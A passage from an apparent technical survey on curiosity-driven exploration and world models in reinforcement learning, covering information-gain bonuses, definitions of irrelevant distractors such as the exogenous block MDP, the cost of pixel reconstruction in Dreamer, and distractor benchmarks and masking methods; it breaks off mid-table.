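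The formula departs from theory by adding up the deviations over all entries of the latent state. With only five networks, a plan can reveal at most which of the five is right, so one observation could use up the whole reward. Adding up the deviations removes this limit, but the total is no longer a strict bound on information gain. Without this step, the agent stopped making progress early in a maze that it otherwise explored well.

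They compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, with five runs each and no task reward. All agents used the same world model and differed in their bonus. The other six methods were Plan2Explore, random network distillation, inverse-dynamics curiosity, APT (which rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many different states), E3B (which rewards novelty within an episode) and a product of E3B and Plan2Explore. Seven tasks had no added noise. The other five were versions of these in which an action by the agent randomly changed something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor or walls.

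| Task | Without noise | With noise the agent can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom (seven rooms in a row) | About ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore | Ahead of Plan2Explore; the other five near zero |
| KeyCorridor (find a key, then a locked room) | About level with APT | Ahead of Plan2Explore; the other five near zero |
| ObstructedMaze (hidden keys, blocked doors) | APT had about twice as many successes | Ahead of Plan2Explore; the other five near zero |
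| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | Covered the maze first | Kept nearly all its coverage; Plan2Explore lost some |
| Puzzle (nine linked buttons) | Level with APT and inverse-dynamics curiosity | Behind E3B × Plan2Explore |
| Cube-Triple (arm moving three cubes) | Widest lead over all rivals | Not tested |
| Scene (arm with drawer, window and buttons) | Plan2Explore and random network distillation finished first | Not tested |

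The first three rows, which use MiniGrid worlds, are the clearest evidence that disagreement resists noise, because every method without an ensemble fell to near zero. But E3B × Plan2Explore also fell to near zero, although it uses the same ensemble, so disagreement did not protect the agent once the researchers multiplied it by a novelty bonus. Plan2Explore also lost coverage in the noisy AntMaze, so Joseph and colleagues overstate the case when they call both it and Conditional Information Gain immune to this noise by construction.

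Conditional Information Gain had the highest average over all twelve tasks, but it was beaten on the noise-free version of ObstructedMaze, which shows that seeking information is not always the best way to find a goal. In that maze, the agent must move a ball, open a box and use the key inside. Joseph and colleagues attribute APT's success to the variety of situations it produces within an episode, which suits this kind of task. They have no clear explanation for the success of E3B × Plan2Explore on the noisy puzzle.

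### Testing the ideal with an alarm

Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent that perfectly maximises its bonus collects the best evidence. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose either to *inspect*, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display, or to *play*, which keeps the display on. The display answers button presses with random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm whichever it chooses.

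The researchers compare the two choices by asking whether an agent that makes one could produce a record like the one the other choice gives. An inspecting agent knows the odds, so it could toss its own coins to produce a record just like the display's. A playing agent cannot produce the answer to the inspection, because however long it has waited in silence, the alarm might still ring later. In the worst case it can do no better than guess, with an error of 1/2. Inspection is therefore strictly better.

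An agent that maximises surprise nevertheless chooses to play, whatever the discount factor. The first observation carries 2 bits either way, but afterwards the display supplies 1 bit every other step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to about 50 bits. An agent that sums a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more also plays, because the display keeps showing a variety of symbols. So does an agent rewarded for empowerment, meaning its influence over what it will observe, because pressing buttons changes the digits. In other small examples, agents that maximise the variety of states they visit also pass up informative choices.

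Rewarding information gain works better. An agent that discounts future information inspects, because inspection immediately provides one bit that would otherwise arrive gradually. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent, because it expects to collect all 2 bits that the alarm's timing holds under the researchers' prior whether or not it inspects. After ten silent checks, the agent gives a later alarm a probability of only about one in a thousand.

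Whether that indifference is a failure depends on the standard. The remaining uncertainty vanishes when averaged over the agent's beliefs. Viteri and colleagues instead require the evidence to be good in every possible world, including one where the alarm rings after a million checks. The difference should matter to a designer worried about rare cases, though one who trusts the agent's prior may not mind it.

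Rewards that measure belief change differently from information gain can lead an agent to a clearly worse choice. Suppose there are four unknown fair bits. The first option reveals all four at once, and the second reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four bits at once raises the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit removes a total probability of 1/2 from the worlds it rules out and adds it to the remaining ones, for a reward of 1, so the second option earns 3. The agent still prefers the second option with a discount factor of 0.9. The Hellinger distance, a related measure, leads to the same mistake.

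Information gain avoids this because the expected gains from successive steps add up to the gain from learning everything at once. Viteri and colleagues proved that, as a result, a policy that collects strictly better evidence always has a higher expected total. The proof assumes that there are finitely many actions, observations and possible worlds, that the agent gives each world a positive probability, and that it adds up its information over an unlimited time without discounting. The same holds for the Brier reward, the sum of squared changes in the probabilities.

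If the agent considers infinitely many worlds possible, the prior must also have finite entropy, and every sequence of worlds must contain a subsequence whose behaviour approaches that of some world in the set. The alarm example violates the second condition. As the delay grows, the machines approach one where inspection indicates that an alarm will sound, but it never does. The agent doesn't consider such a machine possible.

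The guarantee also does not hold in general when information is discounted. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between one option that reveals a bit immediately and another that reveals the same bit and a second one after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 1 bit and the other about 0.73 bits, so the agent picks the option that reveals less.

Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that ranks policies correctly for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They tested a simplified version in 22 small sets of four or eight worlds, choosing policies for three steps and testing them on four. The simplified score beat the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. It never beat the Brier reward in an earlier benchmark.

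## What makes an observation irrelevant

An agent that maximises information gain values a bit of information about a maze's layout no more than a bit about its wallpaper. Surprise, novelty and learning progress don't depend on the task either, since each compares an observation only with the agent's model or past experience.

Predictability can't fill this gap, because it is independent of relevance. Consider a delivery robot that has to cross a street:

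| | Matters for the crossing | Doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict | A pedestrian who may step off the kerb | Static on a broken advertising screen |
| Easy to predict | A wall across the path | A short advertising video that loops |

Predictability doesn't determine whether an observation is relevant. A robot that ignored everything it couldn't predict would filter out static but might hit a pedestrian. If it ignored everything it could predict, it would filter out a looping video but drive into a wall.

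### Learnable but useless

Bonuses for reducible error discourage agents from watching static but still reward them for anything they can learn, such as a long film. Suppose a button shows the next frame of a fixed two-hour film, and the model initially considers 256 pictures equally likely for each frame. The film has 172,800 frames, and none is random, so the agent gains 8 bits of information when it first sees each one, and a bonus for reducible error gives it the same 8 bits. An unexplored room gives about 7 bits and takes ten steps to reach, so the agent watches the whole film before it visits any room.

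Other bonuses based on learnability also reward the agent for watching the film. Networks in an ensemble make different predictions for a frame they have never trained on, so a bonus based on their disagreement rewards the agent for seeing it. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, gives little reward during the first showing, when each new frame is as hard to predict as the last. If the film repeats, the method rewards the agent for as long as the model is still memorising it.

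A sequence with a hard hidden rule causes a different problem. Suppose a screen shows digits, and each digit is the last digit of the sum of those shown 3, 17 and 40 presses earlier. Knowing only two of the three earlier digits doesn't help predict the next one, so half-learning the rule doesn't reduce a network's error. If the network would eventually find the rule, the error is entirely reducible, and an exact bonus for reducible error gives 3.3 bits per press until then. The critic of Bhaskara and Wang would avoid this problem because it treats what the model has not yet learned as noise. But it would also treat the digits as noise if they were the combination to a door the agent had to open.

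The agent does leave the film eventually, but some sources of new observations never run out. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. The researchers studied the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, using a program that chose the agent's next practice task and favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 minor variations, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete.

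The agent learned 55 tasks when it chose them by learning progress, compared with 4 when it chose at random. But the 55 included only 9 of the 15 interesting tasks. The researchers then had the language model GPT-3 judge which tasks were boring and made those a thousand times less likely to come up. The agent now learned 82 tasks, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones. So spending that much time on near-duplicates had been an inefficient way to learn even the near-duplicates. The experiment concerns the choice of tasks rather than an exploration bonus, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as interesting, but it does show that learning progress alone is not enough to identify interesting tasks.

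One response is to reward the agent only for information about something it needs to know. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) calls this the learning target, and argues that an agent in a complex environment needs one because there is too much to learn in any reasonable time. If the target is the best action, for example, the agent gets no reward for watching the film, because the frames contain no information about which way the exit lies. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) warns that identifying the best action can take an enormous amount of information when there are many actions, so an agent may do better to look for one that is good enough. Either way, someone has to specify what the agent is trying to achieve.

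### What observations alone cannot settle

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *STARWM* with a world model that learns which parts of an image to attend to. By default it learns this without reward, from two signals. One favours regions whose changes reveal which action the agent took. The other favours content that stays similar within an episode but differs between episodes.

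In the Reacher task, an arm has to touch a target that stays still throughout the episode. The agent can't move the target, so only the consistency signal can pick it out. This worked when the background showed video frames in random order, and the agent scored 690 out of a possible 1,000. When the video played in its proper order, the background was also consistent and dominated the signal, and the score fell to 391 even though the target was just as important.

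Adding reward prediction to the attention's training gave scores of 657 with the random frames and 789 with the ordered video. It also helped in a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup. The ball moves passively and doesn't stay put, so neither default signal favours it. Reward prediction raised the scores from 98 and 114 to about 300, which is still low. Each score is an average of three runs. The researchers conclude that a model cannot learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task.

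### The exogenous block MDP

Relevance therefore needs a definition that mentions reward. The most widely used one comes from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021). Its example is an agent walking along a path beside a pond. The agent's camera records its position, but also ducks, ripples and changes in the sunlight. Unlike static, a duck's position now is a good predictor of its position a moment later, so a model that learns to predict the future will learn about the ducks.

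Their definition, the exogenous block MDP, splits the latent state into two parts, $z = (s, \xi)$. The agent's position belongs to $s$, and the ducks belong to $\xi$. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write it in the form

$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(\xi' \mid \xi), \qquad r = R(s, a)$$

This makes several assumptions:

- Neither the agent's actions nor $s$ affects $\xi$, so the ducks don't react to the agent.
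- $\xi$ doesn't affect $s$, so a duck never blocks the path.
- The reward depends on $s$ and the action, and never on $\xi$.
- Each observation can come from only one latent state. This is the *block* assumption, and it means that a perfect encoder could read $s$ off a single image.

Efroni and colleagues also assume that the two parts start out independent. Their formal definition does not specify a reward, because they want the agent to explore before it knows its task, but they describe $\xi$ as having no effect on the task.

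Under these assumptions, an agent can ignore $\xi$ without losing any reward. The best achievable return from a state satisfies

$$V(s,\xi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{\xi'} p(\xi' \mid \xi)\, V(s',\xi') \Big]$$

Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from a guess of $V = 0$ everywhere, converges to the true values. If the current guess doesn't depend on $\xi'$, the probabilities $p(\xi' \mid \xi)$ add up to 1 and disappear, so the next guess doesn't depend on $\xi$ either. With 100 positions on the path and 20 ducks that can each be in 10 places, there are $10^{22}$ latent states, but the agent only needs to tell apart the 100 positions.

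The definition does not depend on predictability. The ducks could follow a fixed loop or jump around at random, and the agent's own movements could be random too.

Moving independently of the agent is not enough for something to count as $\xi$. The pedestrian moves independently of the robot and is therefore exogenous in the ordinary sense, but it belongs to $s$ because a collision would stop the robot. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) likewise count an obstacle in a robot arm's way as part of the state the agent must keep. On a divided freeway, by contrast, the agent can discard the cars on the far side of the barrier because they can never interact with it.

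*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an earlier, looser definition. It covers any part of the state whose next value, given its current value, does not depend on the action or the rest of the state. Wind that pushes a drone around meets this definition but would not meet that of Efroni and colleagues, because it changes where the drone goes.

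### Dividing observations by control and reward

The exogenous block MDP has only two categories, $s$ and $\xi$, and $\xi$ cannot depend on the agent's actions. A television with a remote control therefore belongs in $s$, because the agent's button presses change the picture. This is awkward, since the remote-controlled television is the case that traps many curious agents.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, ask two separate questions about each part of the world: can the agent influence it, and does it affect the reward? They illustrate the four possible answers with someone who wants sunlight in a bedroom. The curtain is controllable and affects the light. A bird outside flies off when the curtain opens, but makes no difference to the light. The weather affects the light but is out of the person's control, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. Here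 are some examples closer to a robot's problems:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can influence it | The robot's own arm, when it has to grasp something | A television with a remote control |
| Agent can't influence it | A traffic light | Leaves moving in the background |

An agent can influence an observation without being able to choose the result. A button press that brings up a random channel still changes what is on the screen, so the television belongs in the top row.

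A single object can also fall into more than one cell. Wang and colleagues built a simulated desk where a robot earns reward for pressing a button that turns a television picture green. The green tint is controllable and relevant. The film on the television is uncontrollable but still relevant, because some scenes are greener than others and this affects the reward.

An agent can safely ignore that film. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts,

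$$r = R(s,a) + R_{\xi}(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ still evolves on its own and doesn't affect $s$. The second part adds the same expected amount to the return of every policy, so it never changes which policy is best. Wang and colleagues also allow a third part of the state, which can respond to everything, including the agent's actions, but affects only itself. The remote-controlled television fits there, and an agent can discard it as well.

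A traffic light is different because its effect on the reward depends on what the agent does. Suppose waiting earns 0, and driving on earns 1 when the light is green and $-10$ when it is red. The difference between driving and waiting is then 1 for green and $-10$ for red. If the light added the same amount to the reward whatever the agent did, this difference would be the same for both colours. The light therefore has to stay in $s$, although the agent can't control it.

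Wang and colleagues also say this, but they summarise useful information as what is both controllable and relevant to reward, which taken literally would exclude the traffic light. Their weather example doesn't quite fit the sum either, because the light entering the room is roughly the brightness outside multiplied by how far the curtain is open. Opening the curtain is always best only because it takes no effort. If it took 0.3 units of effort, it would be worth doing at a brightness of 1 but not at 0.1, so the person would need to know the weather.

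*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) argues that the method tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that may influence the reward. The mathematical structure accounts for these factors, but a trained model might miss them. The training objective favours the smallest $s$ that fits the data, and an agent that has seen few red lights has little evidence that they matter. Most of the experiments also use a simpler version without the third part, because the full version trained more slowly and sometimes performed worse, so they provide little evidence about discarding things that the agent can influence.

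*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) builds all four groups into a pretrained video world model with 350 million parameters. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning with this model raised the average from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants with a changed background, object or maze. The gains were uneven, and on one familiar maze the score fell from 0.524 to 0.398. In four new environments, neither this model nor the one it was compared with did meaningfully better than random actions.

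Every group in this design takes the whole image as input, so the labels describe how the model uses a group and don't guarantee what the group contains. In a test that changed only the background, though, most of the resulting change stayed out of the reward-relevant groups.

### Where the definitions break down

Suppose a robot passes a four-digit code on a wall and needs it 500 steps later to open a door. The code belongs in $s$ because it determines which keys open the door. But the keypad looks the same whatever the code is, so the block assumption fails. An encoder that uses only the current image can't recover the full state, so the agent needs a memory. Wang and colleagues' model can handle this in principle because its encoder also uses earlier latent states and it doesn't rely on the block assumption.

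Learning that the code matters is harder. Until the robot has opened the door once, nothing in its data distinguishes the code from graffiti. Even then, a method that judges relevance by the reward at the current step, as CausalDreamer's reward predictor does, gets no signal that the code is relevant when the robot walks past it, because the reward comes later.

The block assumption also fails when a distractor hides part of the agent. If someone walks in front of the camera and covers the robot's gripper, an open gripper and a closed one produce the same image. The person doesn't affect the gripper or the reward, so the other assumptions still hold. *CF-JEPA* (2026), whose world model uses only the controllable part of its latent state, acknowledges that such a split can't handle a distractor that covers the task. The person's position may be worth knowing in this case, because the robot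 might do best to wait until they move on. If they bumped into the arm instead, the assumption that $\xi$ doesn't affect $s$ would fail.

Changing the task doesn't change the transitions, but it breaks the reward assumption. If the agent beside the pond is told to photograph a duck, the ducks move from $\xi$ to $s$. An object can change columns in the four-way division when the task changes, but it stays in its row because what the agent can influence doesn't depend on what it is rewarded for. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) gives an example with a robot arm that has to move a ball to different places on a table. The arm's final position is a distractor for that task, but a collection of behaviours that also records this position can serve later tasks where it is essential.

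A shaking camera is a less obvious case because it can satisfy all the assumptions. The shake evolves by itself and affects neither the robot nor the reward, so it belongs to $\xi$, and an encoder can still work out the robot's pose if the image shows enough of the surroundings. But some methods also assume that distractors have their own pixels, which is false here. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) trains one model for the relevant part of the world and another for the rest, and combines their images with a mask. This suits leaves in the background behind a car, but a mask can't separate out a camera shake, because the shake moves every pixel, including the car's.

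Wang and colleagues compared three world models on simulated robots with a video playing in the background, with and without a shaking camera. These are average scores over three tasks, with five runs of each:

| World model | Video background | Video background and shaking camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, which reconstructs everything | 228 | 99 |
| Task Informed Abstractions | 407 | 152 |
| Denoised MDP | 598 | 254 |

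Denoised MDP scored highest in both settings but lost more than half of its score when the camera shook, even though its structure can represent the shake. An agent that read the robot's true state directly scored 910. The best image-based method with the shaking camera scored 390 and trained on randomly cropped images, which Wang and colleagues point out amounts to telling the agent what kind of noise to expect.

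If the agent carries the camera itself, every pixel changes whenever it turns. An agent that took "controllable" to mean "changes when I act" would keep everything in the image, including the leaves. The factored transitions still hold, because turning changes only the agent's view of the leaves. The block assumption fails again, since the image doesn't show the leaves behind the agent, but this does no harm as long as each image still reveals $s$.

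## What reconstructing every pixel costs

Suppose a robot has to swing a ball into a cup while a film plays behind it. A model that learns by reconstruction has to redraw both the ball and the film, and the film covers far more pixels.

### How Dreamer learns from images

Agents that learn from images are usually compared with DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

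Its world model has the same parts as the Dreamer that Murphy describes, including the memory $h_t$ and the latent state $z_t$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\Big]$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the error in redrawing the image, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues, all from $h_t$ and $z_t$.
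- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ is the KL divergence between the inferred latent state and the predicted one. Minimising it improves the prediction.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ is the same divergence, but it adjusts the encoder instead, so that latent states become easier to predict.

Training stops reducing either divergence once it falls below 1 nat (1.44 bits).

Reconstructing the image discourages the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. The model could predict that state perfectly, and without reconstruction only the need to predict the reward, which is often sparse, and the end of the episode would count against it. Hafner and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strongly to penalise unpredictable latent states. A strong penalty suits 3D scenes with a lot of detail that is irrelevant to control, while a weak one suits games in which a single pixel may matter. They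 used a small weight for the penalty, combined with the 1-nat floor, for every task.

### What a small ball is worth

If the ball covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, it accounts for 0.4% of the pixel terms in the loss.

The loss depends on the size of each pixel's error as well as the number of pixels. Suppose the image is grey, with values from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error summed over the pixels. If the ball covers 16 pixels and is 0.5 lighter than the wall behind it, leaving it out adds $16 \times 0.5^2 = 4$ to the loss. If half of the image brightens or dims by 0.1 as the film plays, ignoring the change adds $2{,}048 \times 0.1^2 \approx 20$. Recording this small change in brightness therefore reduces the loss about five times as much as recording the ball.

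The penalty on unpredictable latent states does little to keep such detail out. One unexpected bit raises the divergence by 0.69 nats, which adds 0.07 to the encoder's loss. If that bit records a pixel that is black or white at random, it reduces the squared error by 0.25, so storing static lowers the total loss until the latent state is full. In the configuration used by Zhang and colleagues, who developed the world model STARWM, $z_t$ has 32 variables with 32 possible values each and can hold at most 160 bits. The ball's position takes up to 12 bits and reduces the error by 4, or about 0.33 per bit, which is only slightly more than static does. The change in the light takes one bit and reduces the error by 20.

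Thousands of pixel errors can also outweigh the error in predicting the reward. *DreamerPro*, a variant of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, multiplies its reward loss by 1,000 by default. *HarmonyDream* (2023) instead adjusts the loss weights automatically during training, which improved DreamerV3 on robot manipulation tasks and in Minecraft.

Giving reward more weight doesn't fully solve the problem, because predicting reward can take less information than choosing actions. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* gives the example of a simulated human that earns reward for moving forward. The movement of the body's centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but the agent may need the full pose to choose its next action.

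The same paper tested whether backgrounds use up a model's capacity by training Dreamer to make a two-legged simulated cheetah run, with world models of half, normal and double size. Against a plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the cheetah. Against a complex background, all three did much worse, and performance rose with size, as one would expect if the background were taking up capacity. Even the largest model didn't close the gap, so adding capacity is an inefficient way to deal with distractors.

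### Static and film do different harm

If the background is a new random picture at every step, the past doesn't help predict it, so the encoder has to pass each picture through $z_t$ afresh, and that information is useless at the next step. If the background is a film playing in order, each frame largely follows from the last, and the model can carry the film in its memory. The divergence penalises only what the memory did not predict, so it no longer discourages storing the film. But the network that predicts the robot's movements now has to predict the film as well.

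Zhang and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with both kinds of background on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks scored up to 1,000. The agent did worse with the film played in order than with random frames on four of the six, although it had three times as much training with the film. On Walker Walk, where a two-legged robot has to walk, it scored 954 without distractors, 517 with random frames and 327 with the film. When it had to catch a ball in a cup, it scored 965 without distractors but failed with both backgrounds, scoring 23 and 118.

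Another experiment tested what DreamerV3 stores. In a small test world without meaningful rewards, the agent's actions changed the colour, size and form of a geometric shape, while the shape's position and the background changed at random at every step. Separate networks were trained to read these properties from the model's latent state. They recovered the position almost exactly, with an average squared error of 0.006 compared with 0.071 for always guessing the centre, although the position was useless for predicting anything. They identified the form only 69% of the time, and 29% after the model had imagined 15 steps ahead, when guessing would give 25%. Colour was preserved almost perfectly, probably because it affects every pixel of the shape, whereas swapping a square for a circle mainly changes the edges.

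*Self-prediction* trains a latent state to predict the next one without reconstructing pixels, so it doesn't reward the model for storing unpredictable noise. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes a different weakness. Sobal and colleagues trained models on a million short sequences of a dot moving in front of noise. In some sequences the noise changed at every frame, and in others it stayed the same throughout but differed between sequences. They then tested whether a linear readout of the latent state could locate the dot.

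| How the model learned | Noise that changes every frame | Noise that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Found the dot, but needed careful tuning when noise was strong | Found the dot unless the noise was very bright |
| Self-prediction | Found the dot without special tuning | Lost the dot |
| Inverse dynamics | Found the dot | Found the dot |

The failure on fixed noise follows from the training objective. To stop the latent state from becoming constant, one version of it requires each entry to vary between sequences and the entries to be uncorrelated. An encoder can satisfy everything by copying a few noise pixels:

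1. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero.
2. The noise differs between sequences, so the entries vary enough.
3. The noise pixels are independent, so the entries are uncorrelated.

The total loss is zero, and the latent state contains nothing about the dot. Sobal and colleagues found a similar failure when they replaced the noise with a second dot that never moved. They suggest that a model trained on dashcam videos might likewise learn cloud patterns instead of how other road users behave. Inverse dynamics avoided the problem because the agent's actions moved the first dot, but in a test with three dots it failed to capture useful information that did not concern the agent.

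However, Levy (2026) argues in *Predictive Closure* that self-prediction can keep an unpredictable feature if that feature helps predict others. For example, the colour of a traffic light may be hard to predict, but it helps predict whether the cars will stop. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features became better represented when they helped predict something else.

### Benchmarks with distractors

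Early benchmarks could not reveal these problems because they had plain backgrounds. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black pixels of Atari games with consecutive frames from videos of driving cars and tested four standard learning algorithms on 16 games. The videos ruined performance in some games and hardly affected it in others.

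Agents also played four games with a background of random noise. They did best with black, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, two of the algorithms scored almost as well with noise as with black, but their scores collapsed with video. None of the four algorithms reconstructs images, so a complex background can harm learning even without reconstruction.

The same researchers found that, on some simulated robot tasks, two of the algorithms learned policies as good as before when pure noise replaced everything the agent saw. The robots had learned sequences of movements that did not depend on vision. An agent can therefore appear to resist distractors on such a task without having learned to tell them apart from relevant observations.

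Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) built *The Distracting Control Suite* on top of the DeepMind Control Suite. It has three kinds of distractor:

- **Background:** a real video, or a single frame of one, fills the scene behind the robot.
- **Colour:** every object, including the robot, changes colour.
- **Camera:** the viewpoint shifts, rolls and moves closer or farther away.

Each distraction can stay fixed during an episode or change smoothly, and a scale from 0 to 1 sets how severe the colour and camera changes are. The easy setting uses 0.1 on this scale and four videos, and the camera can tilt by up to 9 degrees and move up to 15% farther away. The physics stay the same, so any loss in score comes from the changes in what the agent sees.

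The distractors did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. One of the best agents, which trained on randomly cropped images, averaged 820 on six tasks without distractors. With easy distractors that changed smoothly, it kept 80% of its score under camera changes, 97% under colour changes and 87% under video backgrounds. Multiplying these gives 68%, but with all three together it kept only 42%, or 343 points. On the medium setting it scored 103, barely better than an agent whose camera faced the wrong way.

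Later papers use this suite's name for quite different tests. Some include only the background, and some shuffle the video frames, which removes the predictability that makes videos hard for some models.

### Giving distractors their own model

One way to keep reconstruction is to let a second model do the irrelevant part of it. This is the approach of *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, whose mask $M$ has a learned value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and blends the task model's image, $\hat o^+$, with the distractor model's, $\hat o^-$:

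$$\hat o = M \odot \hat o^{+} + (1-M) \odot \hat o^{-}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The task model also has to predict the reward. Meanwhile, a small network tries to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent state, and the distractor model trains to make that network fail. This pushes information about the reward out of the distractor model. The policy then practises only in the task model's imagination, where there is no film.

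The division can fail in two ways. If the distractor model reconstructs too much of the image, it captures the robot as well, and the policy loses information it needs. If it captures nothing, the task model has to reconstruct everything, and the agent works just like Dreamer. To prevent the second failure, the researchers also train the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. They had to tune the weights of these losses separately for different robot tasks.

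The method beat Dreamer on robot tasks with driving videos in the background and coped with new videos after training. Agents trained with random noise did poorly when tested with videos. On three of six Atari games with no added distractors, the method learned much better than DreamerV2. But it uses the reward to distinguish its two models, and early in training the reward is often sparse and noisy. The researchers expect the method to weaken when rewards are very rare, which is also when an agent most needs to learn from images.

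### Learning where to look

Two methods from 2026 build on DreamerV3 and learn which parts of the image to keep. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, apply a mask before the encoder sees the image:

1. A small network takes the previous latent state and gives each cell of an 8 by 8 grid a probability of being kept. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels.
2. The model samples a mask from these probabilities and multiplies the image by it.
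3. The encoder receives the masked image along with the mask itself, so that it can tell a dark pixel from a suppressed one.
4. The decoder redraws only the masked image.

If the mask keeps four of the 64 cells, the 16-pixel ball makes up about 6% of the remaining pixels, up from 0.4%. A penalty on the average probability keeps the mask small. Alone, this penalty would favour a mask that hides everything, so the model also has to infer the agent's action from the change between successive encoded images. This inverse-dynamics signal is the main source of information about what is relevant. The mask is computed from the previous latent state, before the model receives the new image, so an object that suddenly appears in a suppressed cell could be missed at first.

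STARWM separates the choice of where to look from the choice of what to record. Four learned queries each select regions of an intermediate feature map, whose 8 by 8 grid can be too coarse for very small objects. The contents of those regions go into the latent state. A separate compressed code represents the rest of the image and is not used in imagination. The decoder combines both to reconstruct the full image. Only the two signals described earlier, inverse dynamics and consistency over time, train the queries. Zhang and colleagues stop the reconstruction error from updating the queries because it would pull attention towards large backgrounds. Performance with random frames collapsed when they removed either this block or the two signals.

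The table gives average scores over six tasks. The two papers used different tasks and amounts of training, so each method's score is comparable only with the DreamerV3 row above it.

| Agent | No distractors | Random frames | Film in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, in the TaskSense tests | 777 | 397 | – |
| TaskSense | 708 | 490 | – |
| DreamerV3, in the STARWM tests | 826 | 247 | 165 |
| STARWM | 794 | 472 | 437 |
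| STARWM with reward prediction | – | 542 | 538 |

Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 without distractors, but its average score was 9% lower, and on Walker Run it scored 474 against DreamerV3's 724. With random frames as distractors, TaskSense scored higher on all six tasks, though both agents practically failed at balancing a pole (140 against 125) and hopping (1.9 against 0.7). These tests kept the camera and the robot's colours fixed and never played the film in order, so they don't show how TaskSense would handle the other distractors in the suite.

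STARWM kept more of its score in both kinds of test and lost little without distractors. In the world of random shapes, it still identified 99.6% of forms after 15 imagined steps. Adding reward prediction helped most on balancing a pole in front of a film, where the score rose from 309 to 771. R2-Dreamer, a Dreamer variant with no image decoder, averaged 574 with the film in order, ahead of both versions, but only 140 with random frames. It took about 10 hours of GPU time per task for a million steps, compared with 34 for STARWM, so redrawing images takes more computing time even when it works.

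### Masking the loss by hand

A designer who knows what the agent looks like can instead show the model where it is in the image. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that learn from videos without recorded actions. Such a model infers a *latent action*, a short code for what changed between two frames, and then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. When the background is plain, most of the change comes from the agent, so the code comes to represent its action, but when a film is playing behind the agent, the code also has to describe what changed in the film.

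Their method, MaskLAM, leaves this design mostly unchanged but counts errors only on the agent's pixels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\|M\|_1}\,\big\|M \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here $M$ is 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere, and $\|M\|_1$ is the number of agent pixels. An existing image-segmentation model, SAM 2.1, produces the mask after someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame. The box determines what counts as relevant, so the method needs neither rewards nor action labels at this stage. It later uses a small set of labelled actions to translate the codes into real actions.

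Fechner and colleagues compared MaskLAM with LAPO, the same kind of model without the mask, and with LAOM-Labels, which sees real action labels during training. They did not compare it with DreamerV3, which learns from its own actions and rewards. The first two columns give the return as a percentage of an expert's on four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with all three distractors on the easy setting. The other two give success rates, also relative to an expert, on ten robot-arm tasks with video backgrounds.

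| Method | Control tasks, no distractors | Control tasks, distractors | Robot arm, no distractors | Robot arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
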